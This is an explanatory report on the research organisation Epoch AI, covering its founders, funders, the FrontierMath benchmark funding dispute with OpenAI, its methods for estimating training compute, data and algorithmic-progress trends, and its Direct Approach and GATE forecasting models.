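# Epoch AI's founders and leaders: their research, their forecasts and the departure to Mechanize

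## Who founded Epoch AI, who runs it now and who pays for it?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on artificial intelligence (AI), tests what AI models can do and forecasts how the technology will develop. Much of its work concerns compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. During training, a developer runs a model over large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability distribution over years.

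The subjects vary a good deal from month to month. In Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score for a new Anthropic model on Epoch's capabilities index and an estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. They also reported an experiment in which a freely downloadable model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

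### The founding

Jaime Sevilla grew up in Torrejón de Ardoz, an industrial suburb of Madrid, and studied mathematics and computer engineering at the Complutense University. In his first year there, he gave a talk on rationality and AI at his old high school. Pablo Villalobos, a pupil who heard the talk, later became Epoch's first volunteer. Henshall (2024) tells the story in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a profile for TIME.

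Sevilla began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020. Stuck at home during the pandemic, he looked for a systematic account of trends in machine learning and found that nobody had written one. He and Villalobos started going through hundreds of academic papers in their spare time, recording how much compute and data developers had used for each significant model. The job was too big for two people, so Sevilla paused his doctorate and put out a call for volunteers. Those who answered became the first Epoch team. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* dates this volunteer group to 2021.

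Early in 2022 the group published its first large paper, on the growth of training compute. The response encouraged Sevilla to ask philanthropic donors for money. At a retreat in April 2022 the members decided to form an organisation and chose its name with the help of a Twitter poll. In its founding announcement, Epoch AI said it aimed to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It advertised salaries of $60,000 for entry-level posts and $80,000 for senior ones.

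The announcement named seven founders, and they have since scattered:

- Jaime Sevilla, the first director, still leads the organisation.
- Tamay Besiroglu, the associate director, had worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and led strategy for the forecasting site Metaculus; he left in 2025 to start the company Mechanize.
- Lennart Heim, who advised on strategy, went to the RAND Corporation, a think tank, to lead its research on compute.
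- Marius Hobbhahn, who built models of AI timelines, left to found Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.
- Pablo Villalobos stayed on as a staff researcher but had gone from the staff list by April 2026.
- Anson Ho, a physics graduate, was still a researcher at Epoch in April 2026.
- Edu Roldán, a software engineer, was also still on the staff at that date.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who went to Mechanize with Besiroglu, joined Epoch's staff after it was founded. Both worked on GATE, Epoch's 2025 model of how AI automation might affect the economy.

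### Leadership, board and staff

Epoch AI's leaders have changed less than their titles. Sevilla was director in 2022, was executive director in the spring of 2026 and is now chief executive officer, according to Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page. María de la Lama, whose background is in philosophy, communications and running nonprofits, was head of operations and is now chief operating officer, the title on Epoch AI's *María de la Lama* page. Yafah Edelman, formerly head of data and trends, is now chief strategy officer. The publications on Epoch AI's *Yafah Edelman* page include a series of opinion polls, one of which found that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

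Below them, Epoch AI's April 2026 staff list, *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, has 23 names. The senior researchers were David Owen, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Greg Burnham and Ben Cottier. Outside advisers included Miles Brundage and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, which forecasts very fast progress.

For its first years Epoch had no board of its own. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, lending Epoch its legal status and handling much of the administration. Epoch became an independent US charity in early 2025, and its report on that year named a board of four: Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra, Sevilla and de la Lama (Epoch AI, 2026). Sevilla and de la Lama are also executives, whom a board would ordinarily supervise. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main donor, when he advised Epoch in 2022.

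Epoch AI's staff is international, though people sometimes wrongly describe it as largely Spanish. Henshall found the employees "scattered around the world" in 2024, Epoch AI's *Join us in understanding the path of AI* calls the team global, and its *For press* places the headquarters in San Francisco. Several founders and leaders are Spanish. Sevilla has also served as interim director of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group working on global risks in Spanish-speaking countries, according to the *Jaime Sevilla* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where he has been a research affiliate.

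Epoch AI grew slowly at first. Its *2022 impact report* counted 13 people, who together did the work of nine full-time employees. Henshall gave the same figure of 13 in June 2024. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI had 21 full-time staff.

Spending grew faster than headcount. In the first report, Epoch budgeted $2.64 million for the year from October 2023 and $3.42 million for the year after. It spent $5 million in 2025, 70% more than in 2024, so 2024 spending was roughly $2.9 million, close to the plan. Epoch raised much more than it spent, with $10.3 million coming from donors and clients in 2025 and, by the same arithmetic, about $7.4 million in 2024.

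### Who pays

Most of the money comes from one donor, Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder that went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists its grants:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
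| March 2025 | $70,000 | FrontierMath improvements |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data centre tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

These add up to about $47.8 million. Nearly half of that comes from the October 2026 grant, which is more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025. The other donations with published amounts come to about $2.2 million, including $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $600,000 from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and $200,000 from the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner for a pilot benchmark. Coefficient Giving gave about 96% of the listed donations, which don't include the fees Epoch also earns.

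The donor, Coefficient Giving, also uses Epoch's research. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its AI governance and policy grantmaking, told Epoch that Coefficient's grant strategy depends partly on AI timelines, and that Epoch's reports often supply the numbers for its timelines analysis. Coefficient therefore has good reason to want accurate figures, but it could also close most of Epoch by withdrawing its funding.

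Epoch earns fees from commissioned projects and consultations, and carried out 13 of them in 2025. The clients it has listed over the years include the UK and EU governments' AI bodies, the hedge fund Bridgewater, the investment firm Sequoia and the electricity research institute EPRI. Epoch has also worked for the companies whose models it measures. OpenAI commissioned a mathematics benchmark, Google DeepMind paid for model evaluations and a report on AI in 2030, xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model, and Anthropic had a small benchmark pilot in 2024. Epoch says that it prefers work it can publish, asks for full editorial independence over publishable results, and charges at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its clients.

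Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It argues that these shares will gain most in the scenarios where its work matters most, so it would have more money when it needed it. This is a sensible hedge, but it also gives Epoch a financial stake in the industry it reports on and forecasts.

### A policy of having no policy

Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies. For instance, several laws apply stricter rules to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Epoch might estimate how many developers such a threshold would cover, and point out that the threshold must rise to keep that number small, but it would not say whether the law is good. Staff may give their own opinions, which differ widely. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla wrote that the staff are split on whether advancing AI will benefit society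 and that the organisation is "decidedly neutral on this question".

Epoch can be neutral in this sense and still contribute to AI development. Sevilla accepted that some projects may speed AI up, and said Epoch would take them on as long as their main purpose was public understanding. Many readers seem content with this. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI said in Epoch's 2025 survey that "all camps" trusted Epoch highly, although Epoch chose which answers to publish.

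### The FrontierMath dispute

The hardest test of the policy came in January 2025. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Most of the problems are unpublished so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. When Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024, no model could solve more than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper appeared with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, this footnote was the first public acknowledgement of OpenAI's connection to the benchmark.

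An Epoch contractor then complained on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, described how Epoch had made the mathematicians sign confidentiality agreements and avoid email and shared online editors to keep the problems from leaking. Epoch had not told most of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for the work and would see most of the problems. The contractor argued that people should know, before they agree to do work, whether it might help make AI more capable.

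Besiroglu replied in the comments that Epoch had made a mistake. He wrote that its contract had kept it from disclosing the source of the funding or OpenAI's access to the data, and that it should have bargained harder. He confirmed that OpenAI could see a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but said there was "a verbal agreement" that it would not train on them.

On 23 January he and Sevilla gave a fuller account in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finishing. For those, it would receive only the statements. A holdout set is a part of a test that the test-maker keeps back to check whether a good score reflects ability or prior sight of the answers. Epoch could test any company's models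 on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Besiroglu first attributed the silence to the contract, but in the later statement he and Sevilla conceded that the contract had allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The restriction presumably covered OpenAI's name and the details of its access. If so, Epoch could have told every contributor about the corporate sponsorship, but it told only some.

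Critics attacked both companies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic about claims for AI, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview for Fortune (Meyer 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*). He wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly. On LessWrong, several commenters thought a ban on training would not solve the problem, because a company that holds a good test can run it on many small experimental models and keep whatever raises the score, without ever training on a single problem. One contributing mathematician doubted that even a written promise would help, because nobody outside OpenAI could check it. One commenter accepted that Epoch had erred but thought the value of informing the world about AI's progress probably outweighed any help the benchmark gave to developers.

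The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that Epoch's holdout set of 50 problems was an illusion. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had said that he believed OpenAI's score was genuine but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen. Under the arrangement of 23 January, OpenAI would see the holdout problems but not their solutions. Romer pointed out that if Epoch could pay mathematicians to solve them, so could OpenAI. He was right that withholding solutions protects a test less than withholding questions, but he offered no evidence that OpenAI had paid anyone to solve the problems.

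Epoch responded by promising to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start. In June 2025 Sevilla added that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access to them and name the funders of each one it released. He admitted that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence" in its FrontierMath results. The ownership rule came too late to cover Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems that OpenAI had already commissioned. Epoch did improve the holdout for Tier 4 by withholding 20 problems entirely, including the questions, which answers Romer's objection for that set.

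Those held-out problems allow a rough check on whether OpenAI's access inflates its scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of those whose solutions it did not. On Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Neither difference was statistically significant. Tier 4 has only 48 problems, so the comparison could miss a modest advantage, but it would probably have revealed a large one. The comparison also concerns a later model than o3.

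Google DeepMind had no such access when it had Epoch test its AI co-mathematician, a research system, in 2026. Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems. This score is not directly comparable with those of other models, because the system had no limit on model calls or generated text, whereas Epoch's standard test stops a model at one million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

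In June 2026 Epoch issued a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Earlier scores, including those of o3 and GPT-5.4, therefore come from a partly faulty test. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected version.

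## What has Epoch AI found about compute, data and algorithms?

A developer can improve an AI model by training it with more compute, more data or better methods. Epoch has tried to measure all three. Much of this work draws on its public database, which covers more than 3,700 machine learning models from 1950 to today, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

### Estimating undisclosed compute

Many developers do not publish how much compute they used, so Epoch's staff estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods.

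One method counts the arithmetic. A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To process one token of text, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, a second step works out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about twice as much as the first. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

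The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. For models that activate only a few of their parts for each token, Epoch counts only the active parameters.

The other method uses hardware figures, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips reach in practice. Large training runs usually reach 30–50%, because chips lose time waiting for data. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, since it often has to guess the utilisation.

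We can compare the two methods using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The first method gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second uses figures from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*: 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 72 days (6.2 million seconds), and each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, that gives 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two estimates differ by about a tenth, although a utilisation of 30% or 50% would change the second to 3 or 5 × 10²⁵.

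If the developer of a closed model reveals too little for either method, Epoch can estimate the model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve linking compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then reads off the amount that would explain the closed model's results. This assumes that the developer's methods are about as efficient as those of its rivals. A company with better methods would appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch warns users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

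Epoch also grades its estimates. It is 90% sure that a "confident" figure is within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time. Taken literally, that grade implies a range from 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders know little more about newer models. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* put one 2026 training run at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP but identified the model only as "probably Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5 as well".

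### How fast training compute has grown

The paper that encouraged Sevilla to seek funding in 2022 was about this question. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected compute figures for 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952. They fitted exponential trends to the data and found three:

| Period | Systems in the fit | Doubling time | Range |
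|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The early trend roughly matches Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density about every two years. Growth sped up around 2010 with the rise of deep learning, which trains networks of many layers. In late 2015, large companies began training models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. Earlier estimates of the recent trend differed widely. One analysis of 15 systems found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, while another found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Sevilla and colleagues thought both analyses used too little data and mixed two trends together.

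The split between large-scale models and the rest was the weakest part of the paper. The researchers chose the large-scale models by intuition, found a statistical rule to match the choice afterwards, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. It made a big difference to any forecast. If compute doubles every 5.7 months, it grows about 4.3-fold a year and nearly 1,500-fold in five years. If it doubles every 9.9 months, it grows only about 67-fold in five years.

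Later data support the faster rate. Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The slower growth that the 2022 paper found for large models was probably noise, as Sevilla and colleagues had thought possible.

### How long the supply of text will last

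Larger training runs usually need more text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues projected when developers would have used all of it. Language datasets were growing by more than 50% a year and the stock of text by only about 7%, so the datasets would eventually catch up with the stock. The researchers estimated the stock of high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and filtered web pages, at about 9 trillion words, and expected it to run out before 2026. They expected lower-quality text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

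They projected the size of datasets both by extending past growth and by calculating it from compute. The calculation used the Chinchilla scaling law, a finding by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind that, for a fixed amount of compute, a model performs best with about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model trained on D tokens then has D/20 parameters, and its training takes 6 × (D/20) × D operations. Compute therefore grows with the square of the dataset's size, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text.

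Two years later, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, raised the estimate of the usable stock to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year. Two discoveries by other researchers account for most of the change. Carefully filtered web text worked better than curated collections, which made the estimated stock of good text about five times larger. Models could also be trained on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

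By then, the 2022 paper's central estimate of all high-quality text had already proved too low. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than that: 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words.

The new date depends on how developers train their models. They often overtrain, which means using a smaller model and more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Overtraining by a factor of 5 would use up the stock in 2027, while a factor of 100 would have used it up in 2025.

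Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably find a way to keep making progress after running out of public text. Private messages and social media posts might delay that point by a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy. Text written by AI models has helped most in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

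Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how quickly this happens, using about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older research collection. Their starting point was the Chinchilla formula:

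L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the model's average prediction error, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from data. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow at a steady yearly rate even if the real ones stay the same. If newer models have lower error than older ones of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, they attribute the difference to algorithms. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the error of models left out of the calculation.

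In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This gain multiplies with the growth in physical compute:

effective compute = physical compute × gain from better algorithms

Between 2014 and 2023, physical compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms were equivalent to a further 22,000-fold increase, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Measured in factors of ten, nearly 60% of that growth came from physical compute. In a separate calculation, compute accounted for 60–95% of the reduction in prediction error and algorithms for 5–40%.

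The figure of 22,000 is very uncertain. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190 times, while one of 4.5 months gives about 17 million. The range is wide partly because better methods and bigger budgets arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues also pointed out that they could not observe a gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in their data. Their estimate covers only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, and leaves out later improvements, such as fine-tuning a model or prompting it to reason step by step.

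Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains by removing important innovations from small models one at a time. They could explain a gain of less than 10 times this way. Other innovations described in the literature added a further factor of less than 10. At small scale, they could therefore account for a gain of less than 100 times, out of the total of 22,000 times.

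Further experiments suggested that some methods save more compute as training runs get larger. The most important is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and increases it a thousandfold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

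If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the two parts of effective compute are not independent. Some of what Ho and colleagues counted as algorithmic progress would have appeared only because developers were also buying more chips, and it would slow if they stopped. Developers with small budgets would also have gained far less from new methods than the largest companies did. Ho and colleagues had warned that gains might depend on scale, and one of them, Neil Thompson of MIT, also co-wrote the later paper. An even more sceptical LessWrong post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, counts the transformer and perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018 as progress in core learning algorithms.

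### Could training runs keep growing until 2030?

In August 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year for the rest of the decade. It examined four possible limits and estimated the largest training run that each would allow in 2030:

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
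| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It did not try to predict whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

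Power was the tightest limit. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, simpler 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. All US data centres were using about 20 gigawatts at the time.

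The main bottlenecks for chips were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the production of memory. Latency is the unavoidable delay in each training step, because signals need time to pass through the model's layers and between chips. The model processes its data in batches, one after another. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from each one.

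Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that the time spent moving data limits training beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the 2030 report's estimate of what is feasible. Developers might get past this limit by using much larger batches, so the 2030 report's estimate depends partly on whether that works.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be 400 times larger, which would take a little over four years to reach at fourfold growth a year. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing it. The guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* is more than twice Grok 4's total, but only about 1/150 of 2 × 10²⁹. Companies may also have put their compute elsewhere. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's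 Josh You said that companies were spending a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training methods.

In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expected Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI, to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in July. Epoch's September ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, put Colossus 2 first among operating sites, with about 946 megawatts for its computing equipment.

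By the hardware method, 1.1 million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, eight times Grok 4's total and about a fiftieth of the 2030 estimate. If capacity kept doubling every seven months, one site could perform the full 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029. But the sites in Epoch's June list grow more slowly, reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. At that pace, a run of this size would be possible in about 2030 only if developers trained for much longer than 100 days or used faster 8-bit arithmetic.

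The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than training compute has. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. It found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant. For training compute to grow four- or fivefold a year, the leading companies must take a larger share of the world's chips or train for longer, and neither can continue indefinitely.

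Frontier labs have some room to use a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of it at the end of 2025, while the 2030 report assumed that a single company might hold 10–40% of data centre chips. However, a forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it does now.

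### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch wanted to measure models' capabilities as well as the compute used to build them. Individual benchmarks do this poorly over long periods, because models soon get nearly everything right and the scores stop rising. Epoch's paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.

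The index uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing. Epoch jointly estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The method uses no information about dates or compute, yet the estimated abilities rise in a roughly straight line over time.

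The units are arbitrary. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, explains that Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Bogaart and colleagues reported in Epoch's newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Its 24-point lead over GPT-5 is larger than GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A model can score high on the index and still fall short at real work. In the same month, Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the index's top two models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The index does broadly agree with other rankings. When *Frontier Lag* replaced it with a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis, the results for two of the study's main hypotheses were still in the same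 direction.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need closer attention, because developers can calculate it before a model is finished. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and so imposes extra duties on its developer. Epoch AI keeps a list of models above this threshold and does not count fine-tuned versions separately.

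The number of models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute can grow quickly. The first model in Epoch's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Estimates matter most for models close to the EU threshold. Epoch's list includes Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a low-precision figure inferred from benchmark scores. If the true amount were half that, the model would fall below the threshold. A regulator can ask the developer for the real number, but Epoch usually cannot. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked developers to publish their figures routinely, partly to give regulators something definite to base rules on.

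## How do its models predict the future, and what do its leaders expect?

Epoch's researchers have built two main models that turn trends in compute and algorithms into predictions about society. The Direct Approach, from 2023, estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI. GATE, from 2025, simulates how investment in AI would change the world economy. Both depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check, and some of the people who built them expect slower change than the models predict.

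### The Direct Approach

If an AI model could write scientific papers that experts could not tell from real ones, it could presumably do much of the work of science. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to estimate an upper limit on the compute such a model would need.

They started from the formula for a language model's prediction error, L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, in which the error falls towards E as the model and its dataset grow. Suppose that E reflects how unpredictable human writing is. The gap L − E then measures how far the model's writing differs from a person's, per token. A judge reading a text gains a little evidence about its author from each token, so a smaller gap means more reading before the judge can be sure. For an ideal judge:

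tokens needed ≈ ln(odds) ÷ (L − E)

Here "odds" means how sure the judge wants to be. In an interactive version of the model, Epoch AI assumed that human judges need about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge. It also assumed that transformative AI must be able to fool human judges for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, a range it chose with scientific papers in mind.

The middle of that range is about 21,000 tokens, which corresponds to about 400 for an ideal judge. At odds of 10 to 1, the gap must be no more than 2.3 ÷ 400, or 0.0058. With Epoch's values for the constants, the training run that reaches that gap with the least compute uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ parameters, 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens and 10³⁴ FLOP. Imitating people is probably not the most efficient route to useful AI, so Epoch moved its estimates closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. In this example, the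 adjustment lowers the requirement to about 2.5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The rest of the model projects how much effective compute developers will have. It multiplies spending on the largest training run by the compute each dollar buys and by the gain from better algorithms. Spending starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows until it reaches a limit, which Epoch put between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output. Epoch ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and recorded the year each run's effective compute first exceeded the requirement.

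In June 2024 Henshall reported the result as a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033. Epoch's page gives an earlier median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch raised its assumptions about spending and algorithmic progress in October 2023, so Henshall's later date may come from an older version. Epoch also warned readers not to take the output as its authors' overall view. When Barnett first proposed the method, he thought it would most likely prove useless for forecasting.

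The answer depends heavily on the length of text the model must imitate. Under the formula, making the text ten times longer multiplies the required compute by about 3 million. Epoch's range for the length therefore spans about 13 orders of magnitude in compute, before the adjustment. Epoch polled its own staff to get the length range and the figure for how slowly human judges work.

The reasoning has other gaps. E is the lowest error that one type of model would reach on one collection of text, which may differ from the unpredictability of human writing. The example above also requires about 6,000 times as much text as Villalobos and colleagues estimated was usable. A paper can also read like real science even if none of its results are true.

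### How GATE works

In the Direct Approach, spending follows a trend. GATE is meant to explain that spending. In the model, people invest in AI because they expect automation to be profitable, and automation produces more output to invest. Erdil started the project and built the first prototype. The paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the process into three parts.

The first part covers compute:

C = Q × S

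C is effective compute, Q is the computing power of all the chips in use, and S is the efficiency of the software. Buying chips raises Q, but about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Research spending improves the software for every existing chip, but improves the hardware only of chips bought later. In both cases, each gain is harder to find than the last.

The second part turns the size of the largest training run, X, into the share of work tasks that AI can do, f:

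f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log X − log X₀) ÷ (log X₁ − log X₀)

The share starts at 10%. It begins to rise when X reaches X₀, about 3.6 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP by default, and reaches 100% at X₁, about 3 × 10³⁶. Developers can make up for a smaller training run, within limits, by letting a model compute for longer on each task.

The third part calculates output:

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

W = (average of wᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

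Y is world output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and A is a constant. W combines the amounts of work, wᵢ, that people and AI "digital workers" do on each task. Because ρ is negative, the tasks depend on one another, and a shortage of work on one limits total output. Economists often call this a Baumol effect, in which activities whose productivity does not rise take up a growing share of the economy and slow its growth.

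A single imaginary planner decides how much output to consume and how much to invest, with the aim of making people as well off as possible over time. One turn of the loop might go like this, using the default values:

1. The planner pays for a training run ten times larger than X₀. The share of tasks that AI can do rises from 10% to 25%.
2. The hardest of these tasks needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a year for each digital worker. At the starting price, 20 cents' worth of chips can supply that, so AI work on these tasks becomes practically unlimited.
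3. People move to the remaining 75% of tasks, each of which gets 1.2 times as many workers as before. Output rises by a factor of 1.2^1.65, or 1.35, from $110 trillion a year to about $149 trillion.
4. If the planner invests a fifth of output in AI, the yearly budget grows from $22 trillion to $30 trillion, which pays for the next turn.

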